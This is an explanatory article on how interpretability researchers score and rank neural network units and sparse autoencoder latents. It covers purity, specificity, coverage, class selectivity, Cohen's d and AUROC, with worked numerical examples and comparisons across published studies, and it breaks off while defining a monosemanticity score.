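# Scoring and ranking neural network features for interpretability by purity and specificity

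## What purity and specificity mean for a unit in a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A trained network has thousands or millions of these parts, and most are irrelevant to any one question, such as how a model refuses a request or recognises a lamp, so researchers need a way to decide which parts to look at first. They usually score every part and start with the highest-scoring ones. Many of these scores are higher for a part that responds to one concept (purity) and does not respond to anything else (specificity). Research groups compute purity and specificity in different ways and combine them into different composite scores, none of which has become standard.

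### Units, activations and latents

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, from the list before it. A *unit* here is anything inside a network that gives one activation per input, which lets researchers rank it. It can be a neuron, a channel in an image network, or a sparse autoencoder latent (explained below). A unit *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds some threshold, usually zero. The input may be an image, a whole text, or a single token, the word fragment that language models read. A *feature* is a unit that a researcher treats as possibly having a single meaning.

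Many neurons respond to more than one concept, which makes them a less obvious choice of unit to rank. These neurons are called *polysemantic*, while a unit that responds to only one concept is *monosemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the study's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons fired on about 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

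One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network with more concepts to represent than neurons can assign each concept to a direction that runs across many neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition can't be the only cause, because Bricken and colleagues trained models in a way that ruled it out and still got polysemantic neurons. They give an example of how this can happen, in which one neuron either fires or does not, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each have a different next word. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the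 model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations to separate the concepts mixed together in them. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder computes a new and usually much longer list, fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), then approximates x as a weighted sum of fixed directions, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry i is a *latent*, and the whole set is the dictionary. Researchers hope that with many entries, and only a few active at a time, each will represent a single concept.

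This leaves a large number of latents to interpret. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. One person spending a minute on each latent would need about 273 eight-hour days to read the largest dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They describe exploring so many features as an open problem.

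Automatic labelling helps with only part of the problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that a language model could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300, where earlier methods cost about $200,000. A researcher would still have to choose which of the 1.5 million labelled latents to use. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that later work often depends on picking out specific features, whether to read them by hand, trace a circuit or steer the model. Tools now have ranking built in. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists latents in a table that the user can sort and filter. Each row shows the latent's activation rate and the model's error rate on the inputs that activate it.

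### Three numbers from four counts

Suppose someone has marked which texts in a collection show a concept. Those texts are the *target set* and the others the *background set*. Every text then falls into one of four cells for a given unit. Here are the counts for an invented unit B on 10,000 texts, of which 200 show the concept:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fires | 180 (hits) | 120 (false alarms) | 300 |
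| B stays silent | 20 (misses) | 9,680 (correct silences) | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- **Purity** is the share of the texts on which B fires that show the concept: 180/300 = 0.60. Statisticians call it precision.
- **Specificity** is the share of background texts on which B stays silent: 9,680/9,800 = 0.988. It equals one minus the false-positive rate.
- **Coverage** is the share of target texts on which B fires: 180/200 = 0.90. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.

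B's specificity is nearly perfect, but its purity is only 0.6 because two in five of its activations are false alarms. Purity compares these 120 false alarms with 180 hits, while specificity compares them with the 9,680 background texts where B correctly stayed inactive. When the concept is rare, false alarms therefore lower purity much more than specificity. If B fired on another 120 background texts, purity would drop to 0.43 and specificity only to 0.976.

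Neither formula includes misses. If we add a thousand texts that show the concept but don't make B fire, purity stays at 0.60 and specificity at 0.988, while coverage falls to 0.15. Purity does fall if B loses hits and keeps all its false alarms. But a unit that fires on only ten texts, all with the concept, scores 1 on both purity and specificity even though it misses 190 of the 200 texts that show the concept.

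Real dictionaries contain units like that. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that activates almost only on apostrophes but misses many of them, because other latents handle the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this is. They had a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activate a latent and counted how often the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the misses, since human annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real activating examples, against 83% for real examples.

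Researchers studying image networks had run into the same problem earlier. Some called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined units of the image classifier AlexNet on 721,536 images from 1,000 categories. With about 720 images per category, the top 60 reveal little about how a unit responds to the rest. The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

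There is still a decent case for tolerating misses. Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on false alarms because these reveal that a unit is polysemantic. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, add that a dictionary often splits one concept among several latents. "Striped belly" may become one latent for stripes and another for bellies. They therefore match each concept to a group of latents and weight precision above recall when choosing its members, since no single member has to catch everything. This argument holds for someone who will assemble the group, but it is much weaker for someone who uses only the top unit. As Tian and colleagues explain, a latent that fires on only some harmful requests shows how the model handles those requests but reveals little about harmful requests in general.

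All these counts also depend on the activation threshold the researcher chooses, so a purity figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. Klotz and colleagues count a latent as on whenever its activation exceeds zero, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features. The Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues examine has a purity of 81% over all the tokens on which it fires, but 25% where it is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5.

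### One word for several quantities

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and "specificity" is probably the most likely to mislead. Bricken and colleagues call a latent specific if the context is usually present when the latent is on, which is purity. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires, so the latent's specificity in their sense is 0.81. In the sense defined above, it is at least 0.9997, because even if the latent fired on every Arabic token, a purity of 81% would mean that it fired on only about three in 10,000 of the other tokens. Templeton and colleagues keep Bricken and colleagues' usage and have a language model grade how well activating text fits a description. Gale and colleagues use the word in the statistician's sense.

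"Purity" has also been used in different senses. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, gives no formula for it and uses it to claim that the neurons in question are not polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) finds the image class that most often activates a latent and defines purity as that class's share of all the activating images. The concept is therefore chosen from the data, whereas unit B's concept was fixed in advance. A second version, which weights each image by activation strength, was higher in every configuration reported, so strong activations are purer here too. *SPARC* (2025) defines a similar "label purity" over only the most strongly activating images, and cautions that incomplete labels can make a good latent look bad or a bad one look good.

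*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking descriptions of units, computes purity as average precision, and van der Ben and colleagues follow it. Average precision is the mean of the precision at every possible threshold, weighted by the recall gained at each. A unit that responds weakly to part of its concept scores lower, because a threshold low enough to include those examples also lets in unrelated ones. The measure therefore combines purity with coverage, but *FADE* describes a unit with a high value as "highly specific to the concept".

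Two other common terms, "selectivity" and "monosemanticity", are further in meaning from purity and specificity. The class selectivity index in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compares average activations. It is defined as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean for the class that activates the unit most and μ₂ is the mean for everything else. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives the example of a unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and to nothing else. Its selectivity index is 1 and its "precision" is 0.11. Purity as defined here would also be 1, so the "precision" in that paper must count images to which the unit does not respond. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) equates monosemanticity with a language model's accuracy in judging whether a new text fits the ones that activate the latent. Scores of this kind are also named inconsistently. *Does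 higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) introduces one as average precision but gives the formula for plain accuracy.

| Word in the source | Who uses it | What they measure | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | Whether activating text fits the concept | Purity |
| Specificity | Gale and colleagues | Share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold | Specificity |
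| Sensitivity | Bricken and colleagues; Tian and colleagues | How often the latent fires on text that fits | Coverage |
| Precision | Klotz and colleagues; *SynthSAEBench* | Share of activating examples with the concept | Purity |
| Class purity, label purity | Jacquier and colleagues; *SPARC* | Share of activating or top images in the commonest class | Purity, with the concept chosen afterwards |
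| Purity | Puri and colleagues; van der Ben and colleagues | Average precision over all thresholds | Purity mixed with coverage |
| Class selectivity | *On the importance of single directions for generalization* | Contrast between mean activations | None |
| Monosemanticity | *Beyond Redundancy* | Accuracy of a language-model judge | None |

### Describing, detecting and influencing

Someone who ranks units may want those that are easiest to describe, best detect a behaviour, or influence it. A single ranking rarely serves all three purposes, and much confusion comes from applying a score built for one purpose to another.

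How easy a unit seems to describe depends partly on the description chosen. EleutherAI treats a written explanation as a classifier with its own precision and recall. In its example, a latent fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. A perfectly describable unit can also be useless for a particular question, as the apostrophe latent would be to someone studying how a model refuses requests.

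Purity, specificity and coverage measure how well a unit detects a behaviour, provided that the labels mark the behaviour itself. Even a good detector may be responding to something else. Klotz and colleagues warn that a latent can correlate with an attribute because of background cues or because the two tend to occur with each other. Labels for a topic are also a poor substitute for labels of conduct. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to deception but caution against reading much into them, because a model can represent lying without producing lies.

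Testing whether a unit influences the network's output requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers raise the unit's activation (*steering*) or remove it (*ablation*) and observe the output. An autoencoder learns only from activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the data that the network never uses, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Templeton and colleagues studied a latent that fires on errors in computer code, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero. They note that these observations show only that the latent responds to bugs. When they then forced the latent to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there.

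A unit can also have influence without being pure or easy to describe. While tracing a circuit in a small language model, EleutherAI found a latent that fires on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, with no pattern that a language model could name from the text. Yet the latent clearly pushes the model's output towards "she", "her" and "herself". It would probably rank near the bottom by purity for almost any concept.

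## Scoring units against labelled examples

A researcher with labelled texts can score every unit in a network by choosing a target set and a background set, reducing each unit's token activations to one value per text, setting a firing threshold, dropping the units that fire almost always or almost never, and computing the measures. Any of the first four steps can change which units rank highest.

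### Choosing the target and background sets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that respond to reasoning. Their target texts came from two collections of problems with written-out reasoning, one of them mathematical, and their background texts from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied how models refuse requests, so they compared prompts from a safety benchmark with neutral text.

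Using general text as the background set shows how often a unit fires in ordinary use. But general text differs from the target set in wording, format and topic as well as in the concept, so a unit that detects any of these differences will score well. A closer background set, such as harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, removes some of these differences but gives no estimate of false alarms on other text.

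A researcher can also use two backgrounds. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares each latent's mean activation on a target pool A with its mean on two other pools, B and C:

s = ½ [z(ā_A − ā_B) + z(ā_A − ā_C)]

Here z rescales each difference across the whole dictionary to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that neither comparison dominates because its numbers are larger. The choice of score affected the ranking, as the latent with the largest raw difference did not come first. Because the formula takes an average, a latent can still rank highly when its difference is large for one pool and very small for the other, so taking the smaller of the two values would be stricter.

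Scores from small sets can be unreliable. Khan and colleagues used 99 prompts to measure which latents are active together, and they treat the resulting statistics as unreliable because so many latents never fired. Purity is undefined for a latent that never fires, since the formula divides by zero. With a small background set, a researcher can also miss false alarms. Unit B, the invented example with a purity of 0.60, fires on 1.2% of background texts. On a background of 100 texts, it has a 29% chance of raising no false alarms and so appearing perfectly pure. On 1,000 texts, that chance is almost zero. If the top of the ranking changes when the researcher uses a new sample of background texts, the set is probably too small.

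### From token activations to one value per text

Labels often apply to a whole text, while a unit has a separate activation on every token. The two common ways to combine these activations are to take their maximum or their mean. Ma and colleagues take the maximum because it keeps the most salient activation and depends less on the length of the text or on how often the same cue recurs. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) subtracts a latent's mean activation on general reference prompts from its mean on target prompts, sets negative results to zero and divides by the largest result for any latent in the dictionary.

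The maximum suits a concept expressed in a word or two. If a unit has an activation of 8 on one token in a 64-token text and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.125, the same as for a unit with an activation of 0.125 on every token. The mean suits a property of the whole text, such as its language or tone, where a single stray activation shouldn't determine the score.

The maximum still depends on length, because a longer text gives a unit more chances to fire. A unit that fires at random on one token in a thousand will fire at least once in 6% of 64-token texts and in 63% of 1,000-token texts. If the target texts are longer than the background texts, this unit will look like a detector of the concept. Cutting all texts to the same length, as Ma and colleagues do, avoids the problem. A quick check is whether a unit's maximum rises with text length within the background set alone.

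### Setting the firing threshold

Zero is the simplest threshold, and it makes sense for sparse autoencoder latents because training pushes most of their activations to exactly zero. It works less well for neurons whose activations are rarely exactly zero. It also counts weak activations the same as strong ones, and weak activations tend to be less pure, as with the Arabic latent.

Another option is to set the threshold at a fraction of the unit's own maximum activation, which allows for units that operate on different scales. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, kept only images that reached 70% of a neuron's maximum activation, up to 100 images per neuron. A single outlier can make the threshold too high. If a unit usually reaches 5 but once reached 50, a 70% threshold is 35, which leaves only one example.

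A percentile avoids that because it always keeps the same share of examples. For the same reason, it makes every unit appear to fire equally often and keeps weak activations when a unit has nothing stronger. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, combines the two rules. It takes up to 50 words that activate a latent most strongly and keeps those whose activation is in the top 75% or exceeds a quarter of the maximum. For one of their measures, Ma and colleagues instead set the threshold at half the standard deviation of the baseline activations, or 0.01 if that is larger.

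A researcher can also search for the threshold that best separates the two sets. Gale and colleagues did this by maximising *informedness*, which is coverage plus specificity minus one. This kind of search inflates every unit's score because it uses the same data to choose the threshold and compute the measures, so a researcher should choose the threshold on one half of the data and compute the measures on the other. However the threshold is chosen, it helps to compute purity and coverage at several thresholds. If a small change in the threshold moves a unit from the top of the ranking to the middle, the unit's position depends more on the threshold than on how well it matches the concept.

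### Dropping units that fire too often or too rarely

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) defines a latent's *activation density* as the proportion of tokens that activate it. Researchers often set limits on density before ranking latents, and the upper and lower limits have different justifications.

A unit that fires on almost every text can't be pure for a rare concept. Its purity is at most the share of texts with the concept divided by the share of texts on which it fires. If 2% of texts show the concept and a unit fires on 80% of them all, its purity can't exceed 0.025. Ranking by purity therefore puts such units low without a filter, but ranking by difference in mean activation can put them high. For example, a unit that averages 50 on background texts and 52 on target texts ranks above one that averages 0 and 1.5, although the second is far more selective.

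Dense latents also tend to be hard to interpret, at least in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures. An early version of the study compared latents from a high-frequency band and found almost none clearly interpretable. The final version samples latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency.

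The lower limit on activating texts guards against high purity by chance. Suppose half the texts show the concept and a latent fires on three texts at random. All three show the concept with probability 1/8, so in a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, about 2,048 would have a purity of 1 by chance. If every latent fired on ten texts, the expected number would fall to 16, and with fifteen texts it would be 0.5. Published minimums are about this size. *BehaviorBox* ignores latents with fewer than 10 non-zero activations, while Tian and colleagues require at least 15 activating texts from 2 million tokens.

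Tian and colleagues also dropped latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own activating texts. Together, the two rules excluded an average of 35% of latents in their smaller dictionaries. In GemmaScope, a family of larger dictionaries, the share rose from 51% at 65,000 latents to 79% at a million. They acknowledge that these exclusions may favour simpler latents. The lower limit on activations can also exclude latents for rare concepts. A latent that detects something found once in a million tokens would fire only about twice in 2 million, so the filter would remove it even if the researcher were looking for that concept. Collecting more target text is a better remedy than lowering the limit, because it adds activations without admitting latents that score well by chance.

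### How purity depends on how common the concept is

Ma and colleagues' equal-sized samples are convenient, but reasoning is unlikely to make up half of all text. The mix has a large effect on purity. Write π for the share of texts that show the concept. A unit then has

purity = (coverage × π) / (coverage × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The numerator is the share of all texts that are hits, and the second term of the denominator is the share that are false alarms. Unit B has a coverage of 0.90 and fires on 1.22% of background texts. With those two numbers held fixed, its purity changes as follows:

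| Texts with the concept | Hits per 10,000 texts | False alarms per 10,000 texts | Purity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 122 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 180 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 900 | 110 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 61 | 0.987 |

The unit is the same in all these rows. One paper could report a purity of 0.987 on balanced sets and another could report 0.60 on natural text for the same latent. Purity figures are therefore comparable only when the concept is equally common in both datasets.

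Rewriting the formula in terms of odds makes it clearer what changes:

purity / (1 − purity) = [π / (1 − π)] × [coverage / (1 − specificity)].

The first factor depends only on the dataset, and the second, about 73.5 for unit B, depends only on the unit. All units scored on the same texts share the first factor, so changing the mix does not change the order of a ranking by purity alone, apart from sampling error. It does change which units pass a fixed cut-off. Unit B would fail a cut-off of 0.75 on natural text and pass it easily on balanced sets. The mix can also reorder a ranking that combines purity with another measure, because on balanced sets most decent units have a purity close to 1 and the other measure determines their order.

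Researchers can measure a unit's coverage and specificity on a balanced set, estimate how common the concept is in the text of interest, and calculate the unit's expected purity in that text. If the text contains a trigger that the background set lacks, the unit's true specificity and purity will be lower than these estimates.

### Class purity and precision among the top examples

Image datasets usually label every image with one of many classes, so a researcher can ask which class a unit prefers without choosing a target in advance. Jacquier and colleagues measure purity against a latent's dominant class, the one with the most activating images, in two ways:

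- **Binary class purity** = (activating images in the dominant class) / (all activating images).
- **Weighted class purity** = (summed activation on images in the dominant class) / (summed activation on all images).

Binary and weighted purity use the same dominant class, chosen by counting images, which can give odd results. Suppose a latent has an activation of 6 on one cat and 1 on each of two dogs. Its dominant class is dog, even though the cat accounts for three quarters of its activation. Its binary purity is 0.67 and its weighted purity is 0.25.

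Rafegas and colleagues had already computed the same activation-weighted share for each class in 2017, but only over a neuron's most strongly activating images. They turned the shares into a "class selectivity index", (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of images and M is the smallest number of classes that covers a chosen share of the activation. With N = 100, more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer of their network scored above 0.6. A score of 0.6 is not very selective, however, because it means that about 40 classes are needed to cover the chosen share of the activation.

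**Precision among the top 100** is the number of images from the most common class among the 100 that activate the unit most strongly, divided by 100. It needs no separate threshold. It can't reach 1 if the class has fewer than 100 images, and images ranked below the hundredth don't affect it.

### The class selectivity index and how it can mislead

Gale and colleagues use the name class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or **CCMAS**, for the other class selectivity index, the one that compares mean activations:

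CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest),

where A is the class with the highest mean activation.

In AlexNet, the hidden unit with the highest CCMAS was unit 31 in layer fc7. It had a CCMAS of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.11 among its top 100 images. Both can be true because CCMAS depends only on the unit's mean activation on its class and its mean activation on other images. A CCMAS of 0.94 means that the first mean is (1 + 0.94)/(1 − 0.94), or about 32, times the second.

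A unit can have a high CCMAS even when its top images come from outside the class. Suppose the class has 720 images, each with an activation of 10, and there are about 720,000 other images. Suppose also that 0.6% of the others, about 4,300 images, have an activation of 50 and the rest have zero. The mean on the other images is 0.3, so CCMAS is (10 − 0.3)/(10 + 0.3) = 0.94, but the top 4,300 or so images, including all of the top 100, come from outside the class. The many images with zero activation keep the outside mean low despite the strong activations. If a few of the class's images reached 50 or more, precision would rise from zero to about 0.11.

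Gale and colleagues point to the same cause, which is that many images do not activate a unit at all, so the share of zeros heavily influences CCMAS. They also constructed a case where CCMAS is misleadingly low. A unit fires strongly on every class but very slightly more on one, so its most active images all come from that class. Its precision is perfect, but its CCMAS is 0.06.

### The margin over the strongest rival

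Comparing the target category with all other data pooled together can hide another category that the unit often fires on. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of target texts, on half the texts in one other category, and on nothing else. If that other category makes up 1% of the non-target texts, the unit's specificity is 0.995, so specificity alone would not reveal the problem.

The **rival margin** addresses this by comparing the target with the single worst competitor. A simple version is

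margin = (firing rate on the target category) − (highest firing rate on any other category),

which gives 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the unit just described. The same subtraction works with mean activations or with CCMAS in place of firing rates.

Gale and colleagues also reported CCMAS for each unit's second-best class, which gives much the same information as a margin. If a high value meant that a unit was selective for one class, the second-best value should be far lower. In the three layers they studied, CCMAS averaged 0.491, 0.844 and 0.848 for the best class and 0.464, 0.821 and 0.831 for the second best. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was "orangutan". The margin of 0.005 alone shows that the "maypole" label is unreliable.

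The margin depends heavily on the choice of categories. AlexNet's training data have separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. A unit that responded equally to all buses would have a margin near zero for each class, even if it were an excellent bus detector. The usual remedy is to compute the margin after merging categories that a reader would consider the same concept.

### Cohen's d, AUROC and firing rates

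For text, where researchers often have just two sets, Ma and colleagues rank latents by **Cohen's d**, the difference between the two means in units of their typical spread:

d = (mean on target − mean on background) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2).

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the target and background sets, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in each. Dividing by the spread puts latents with large and small activations on the same scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 100 best reasoning latents had average scores between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

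A d of 0.8 counts as "large", but that is a modest standard for a detector. If activations in both sets followed bell curves of equal width, a random target text would have a higher activation than a random background text only 71% of the time. If unit B is treated as simply on or off, its d is 3.9 on balanced sets and 7.6 on the natural mix with 2% target texts. The d rises because the larger background set dominates the pooled spread, and B varies less on background texts. Cohen's d therefore depends on the mix too, although it doesn't depend on the unit's scale.

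**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random target text has a higher activation than a random background text, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC requires no threshold, and rescaling the activations doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so a unit can score well even when most of its activations are false alarms. Unit B, again treated as on or off, has an AUROC of 0.944 in every row of the table above, including the one where that share is 93%.

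Ties matter more here than in most applications because a sparse latent is zero on most texts. Ma and colleagues' printed formula gives no credit for ties. It would give unit B 0.889, and it would give a latent that never fires 0 instead of 0.5. AUROC values from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers treat ties differently.

Some scores use only firing rates. Khan and colleagues selected 300 latents with a score based on the difference between a latent's firing rate on task prompts and on neutral text. At any threshold, this difference equals coverage plus specificity minus one, which is informedness. For unit B it is 0.888. Ma and colleagues also tried the ratio of the two rates, after adding 0.01 to each so that a latent with no false alarms doesn't get an infinite score. The addition also usefully limits the scores of latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires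 on 5% of target texts and no background texts scores only 6, while B scores 41.

Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents by Cohen's d, AUROC and frequency ratio in one layer of one model and found substantial overlap between all three lists. Some of this overlap comes from the study's design, because before ranking by AUROC or frequency ratio they removed latents with a d below 0.3, an AUROC below 0.6 or no statistically significant difference between the sets. The latents chosen by AUROC and by frequency ratio had the same mean d (0.830) and the same mean AUROC (0.667), which may mean that not many more than 100 latents passed the filter.

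### The 2020 comparison on AlexNet

Gale and colleagues made a broader comparison, and their measures agreed much less. They took 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet and scored each one on the images that the network had classified correctly. The correlations between the scores were:

| | CCMAS | Coverage at 95% precision | Maximum informedness | Number of classes in the top 100 |
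|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 100 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.68 |
| CCMAS | | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.47 |
| Coverage at 95% precision | | | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Maximum informedness | | | | −0.22 |

The four selectivity measures all correlate positively with each other, but only weakly. Precision and CCMAS have the strongest correlation, and even there one score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. For precision and informedness, the share is 2%. Precision has a strong negative correlation with the number of classes in the top 100, but this is true almost by definition, since a top 100 that mostly comes from one class has little room for others.

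CCMAS was also a poor way to tell units apart. In layer fc7, about two thirds of the units (1,487 of 2,239) had a CCMAS above 0.9, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

Precision had the opposite problem, because the few units it singled out missed most of their class. For one unit in layer fc6, 59 of the top 60 images were monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the dataset had 1,241 monarch images, so the unit's coverage was only 5%, and another 72 monarch images did not activate it at all. When Gale and colleagues required perfect precision, even the best unit had a coverage of only 8%.

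Lowering the threshold to catch more butterflies also admitted many other images. The best unit by informedness, also for monarchs, scored 0.91, which would make it an excellent detector on sets with equal numbers of monarchs and other images. But monarchs are only 0.17% of the images, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the unit's best threshold were not monarchs. That is slightly too high to fit their other numbers, since an informedness of 0.91 and 1,241 monarchs among 721,536 images allow at most about 98%. With either figure, the unit's purity is very low because monarchs are so rare.

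Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers and that signal-detection measures such as coverage and false alarms are better than precision or CCMAS. The second conclusion is more useful today, because the first depends on how strictly one defines "detector", as they say, and AlexNet's raw neurons are a different kind of unit from sparse autoencoder latents.

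### Class purity in 2026

Jacquier and colleagues used class purity to test a change in how sparse autoencoders learn. In their autoencoders, each image keeps only its k most active latents and the rest go to zero. They added a penalty on the activations of latents that fail to make the cut, hoping that each latent would then respond to fewer kinds of image. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on three image models and measured purity on ImageNet's validation images. These are the averages with and without the penalty, for the smallest and largest k:

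| Image model | k | Binary purity, without → with | Weighted purity, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.220 → 0.278 | 0.290 → 0.357 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.103 → 0.124 | 0.167 → 0.201 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.285 → 0.310 | 0.358 → 0.382 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.188 → 0.213 | 0.286 → 0.317 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 32 | 0.244 → 0.384 | 0.417 → 0.553 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 128 | 0.065 → 0.079 | 0.224 → 0.257 |

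The penalty raised both kinds of purity in every configuration. A second penalty, which concentrates activation on fewer latents, gave smaller gains and left binary purity essentially unchanged in one case.

The absolute purity values are low partly because the average latent fires on more images than any class contains. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. With k = 32, an average latent fires on 32/8,192 of them, or about 195 images, so its purity can't exceed 50/195, or about 0.26. With k = 128, it fires on about 781 images and the limit is 0.064. Latents that fire less often can have higher purity, so these aren't strict limits on the averages, but the supervised model's values without the penalty, 0.244 and 0.065, are close to them. Much of the fall in purity from k = 32 to k = 128 therefore probably reflects how often latents fire, and we can learn little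 about meaning by comparing different values of k. Comparisons at the same k are fairer, although the penalty could still raise the average by making some latents fire rarely and others often.

Low class purity doesn't prove that a latent is polysemantic, because the labels may not match the concept it responds to. A latent that responds only to stripes will fire on zebras, tigers and some shirts, so it will score low on class purity.

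Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, avoid several of these problems, but they do so with small networks and artificial data. Their inputs fall into 25 clusters, and they score a neuron by the mean of its squared activation on one cluster divided by the sum of those means over all 25. Using means keeps larger clusters from getting extra weight. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 1/25, or 0.04, which serves as a baseline. They also choose the neuron's cluster from its weights before looking at its activations, which avoids inflating the score by picking the best cluster afterwards.

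They computed the score only for neurons whose weights pointed clearly towards one cluster. The averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.95, depending on the network's activation function. Even 0.44 is eleven times the baseline, but more than half of the neurons averaging 0.44 got most of their squared activation from other clusters. Squaring makes the score more sensitive to strong activations than Jacquier and colleagues' weighted purity, since one activation of 10 counts as much as a hundred activations of 1.

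## Scoring units without labels

All of these measures need someone to label which inputs show the concept. Often nobody has done so, and nobody could list every concept for a dictionary with millions of latents. Without labels, researchers can still score a unit by how similar its activating inputs are to each other, by whether a judge can spot an input that doesn't belong among them, or by whether a language model can describe the unit well enough to predict when it fires. These approaches favour units with one clear meaning, whatever that meaning is, so researchers still have to find the units relevant to their question.

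### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a unit by the similarity of the images that activate it. To compare images they use an *encoder*, a separate image model that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The calculation has four steps:

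1. Run a large, varied set of images through the encoder and compute the cosine similarity s_nm of every pair of images n and m. It is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.
2. Record the unit's activation on each image and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result a_n.
3. Give each pair the weight a_n × a_m, which is high only if both images activate the unit strongly.
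4. Take the weighted average over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m.

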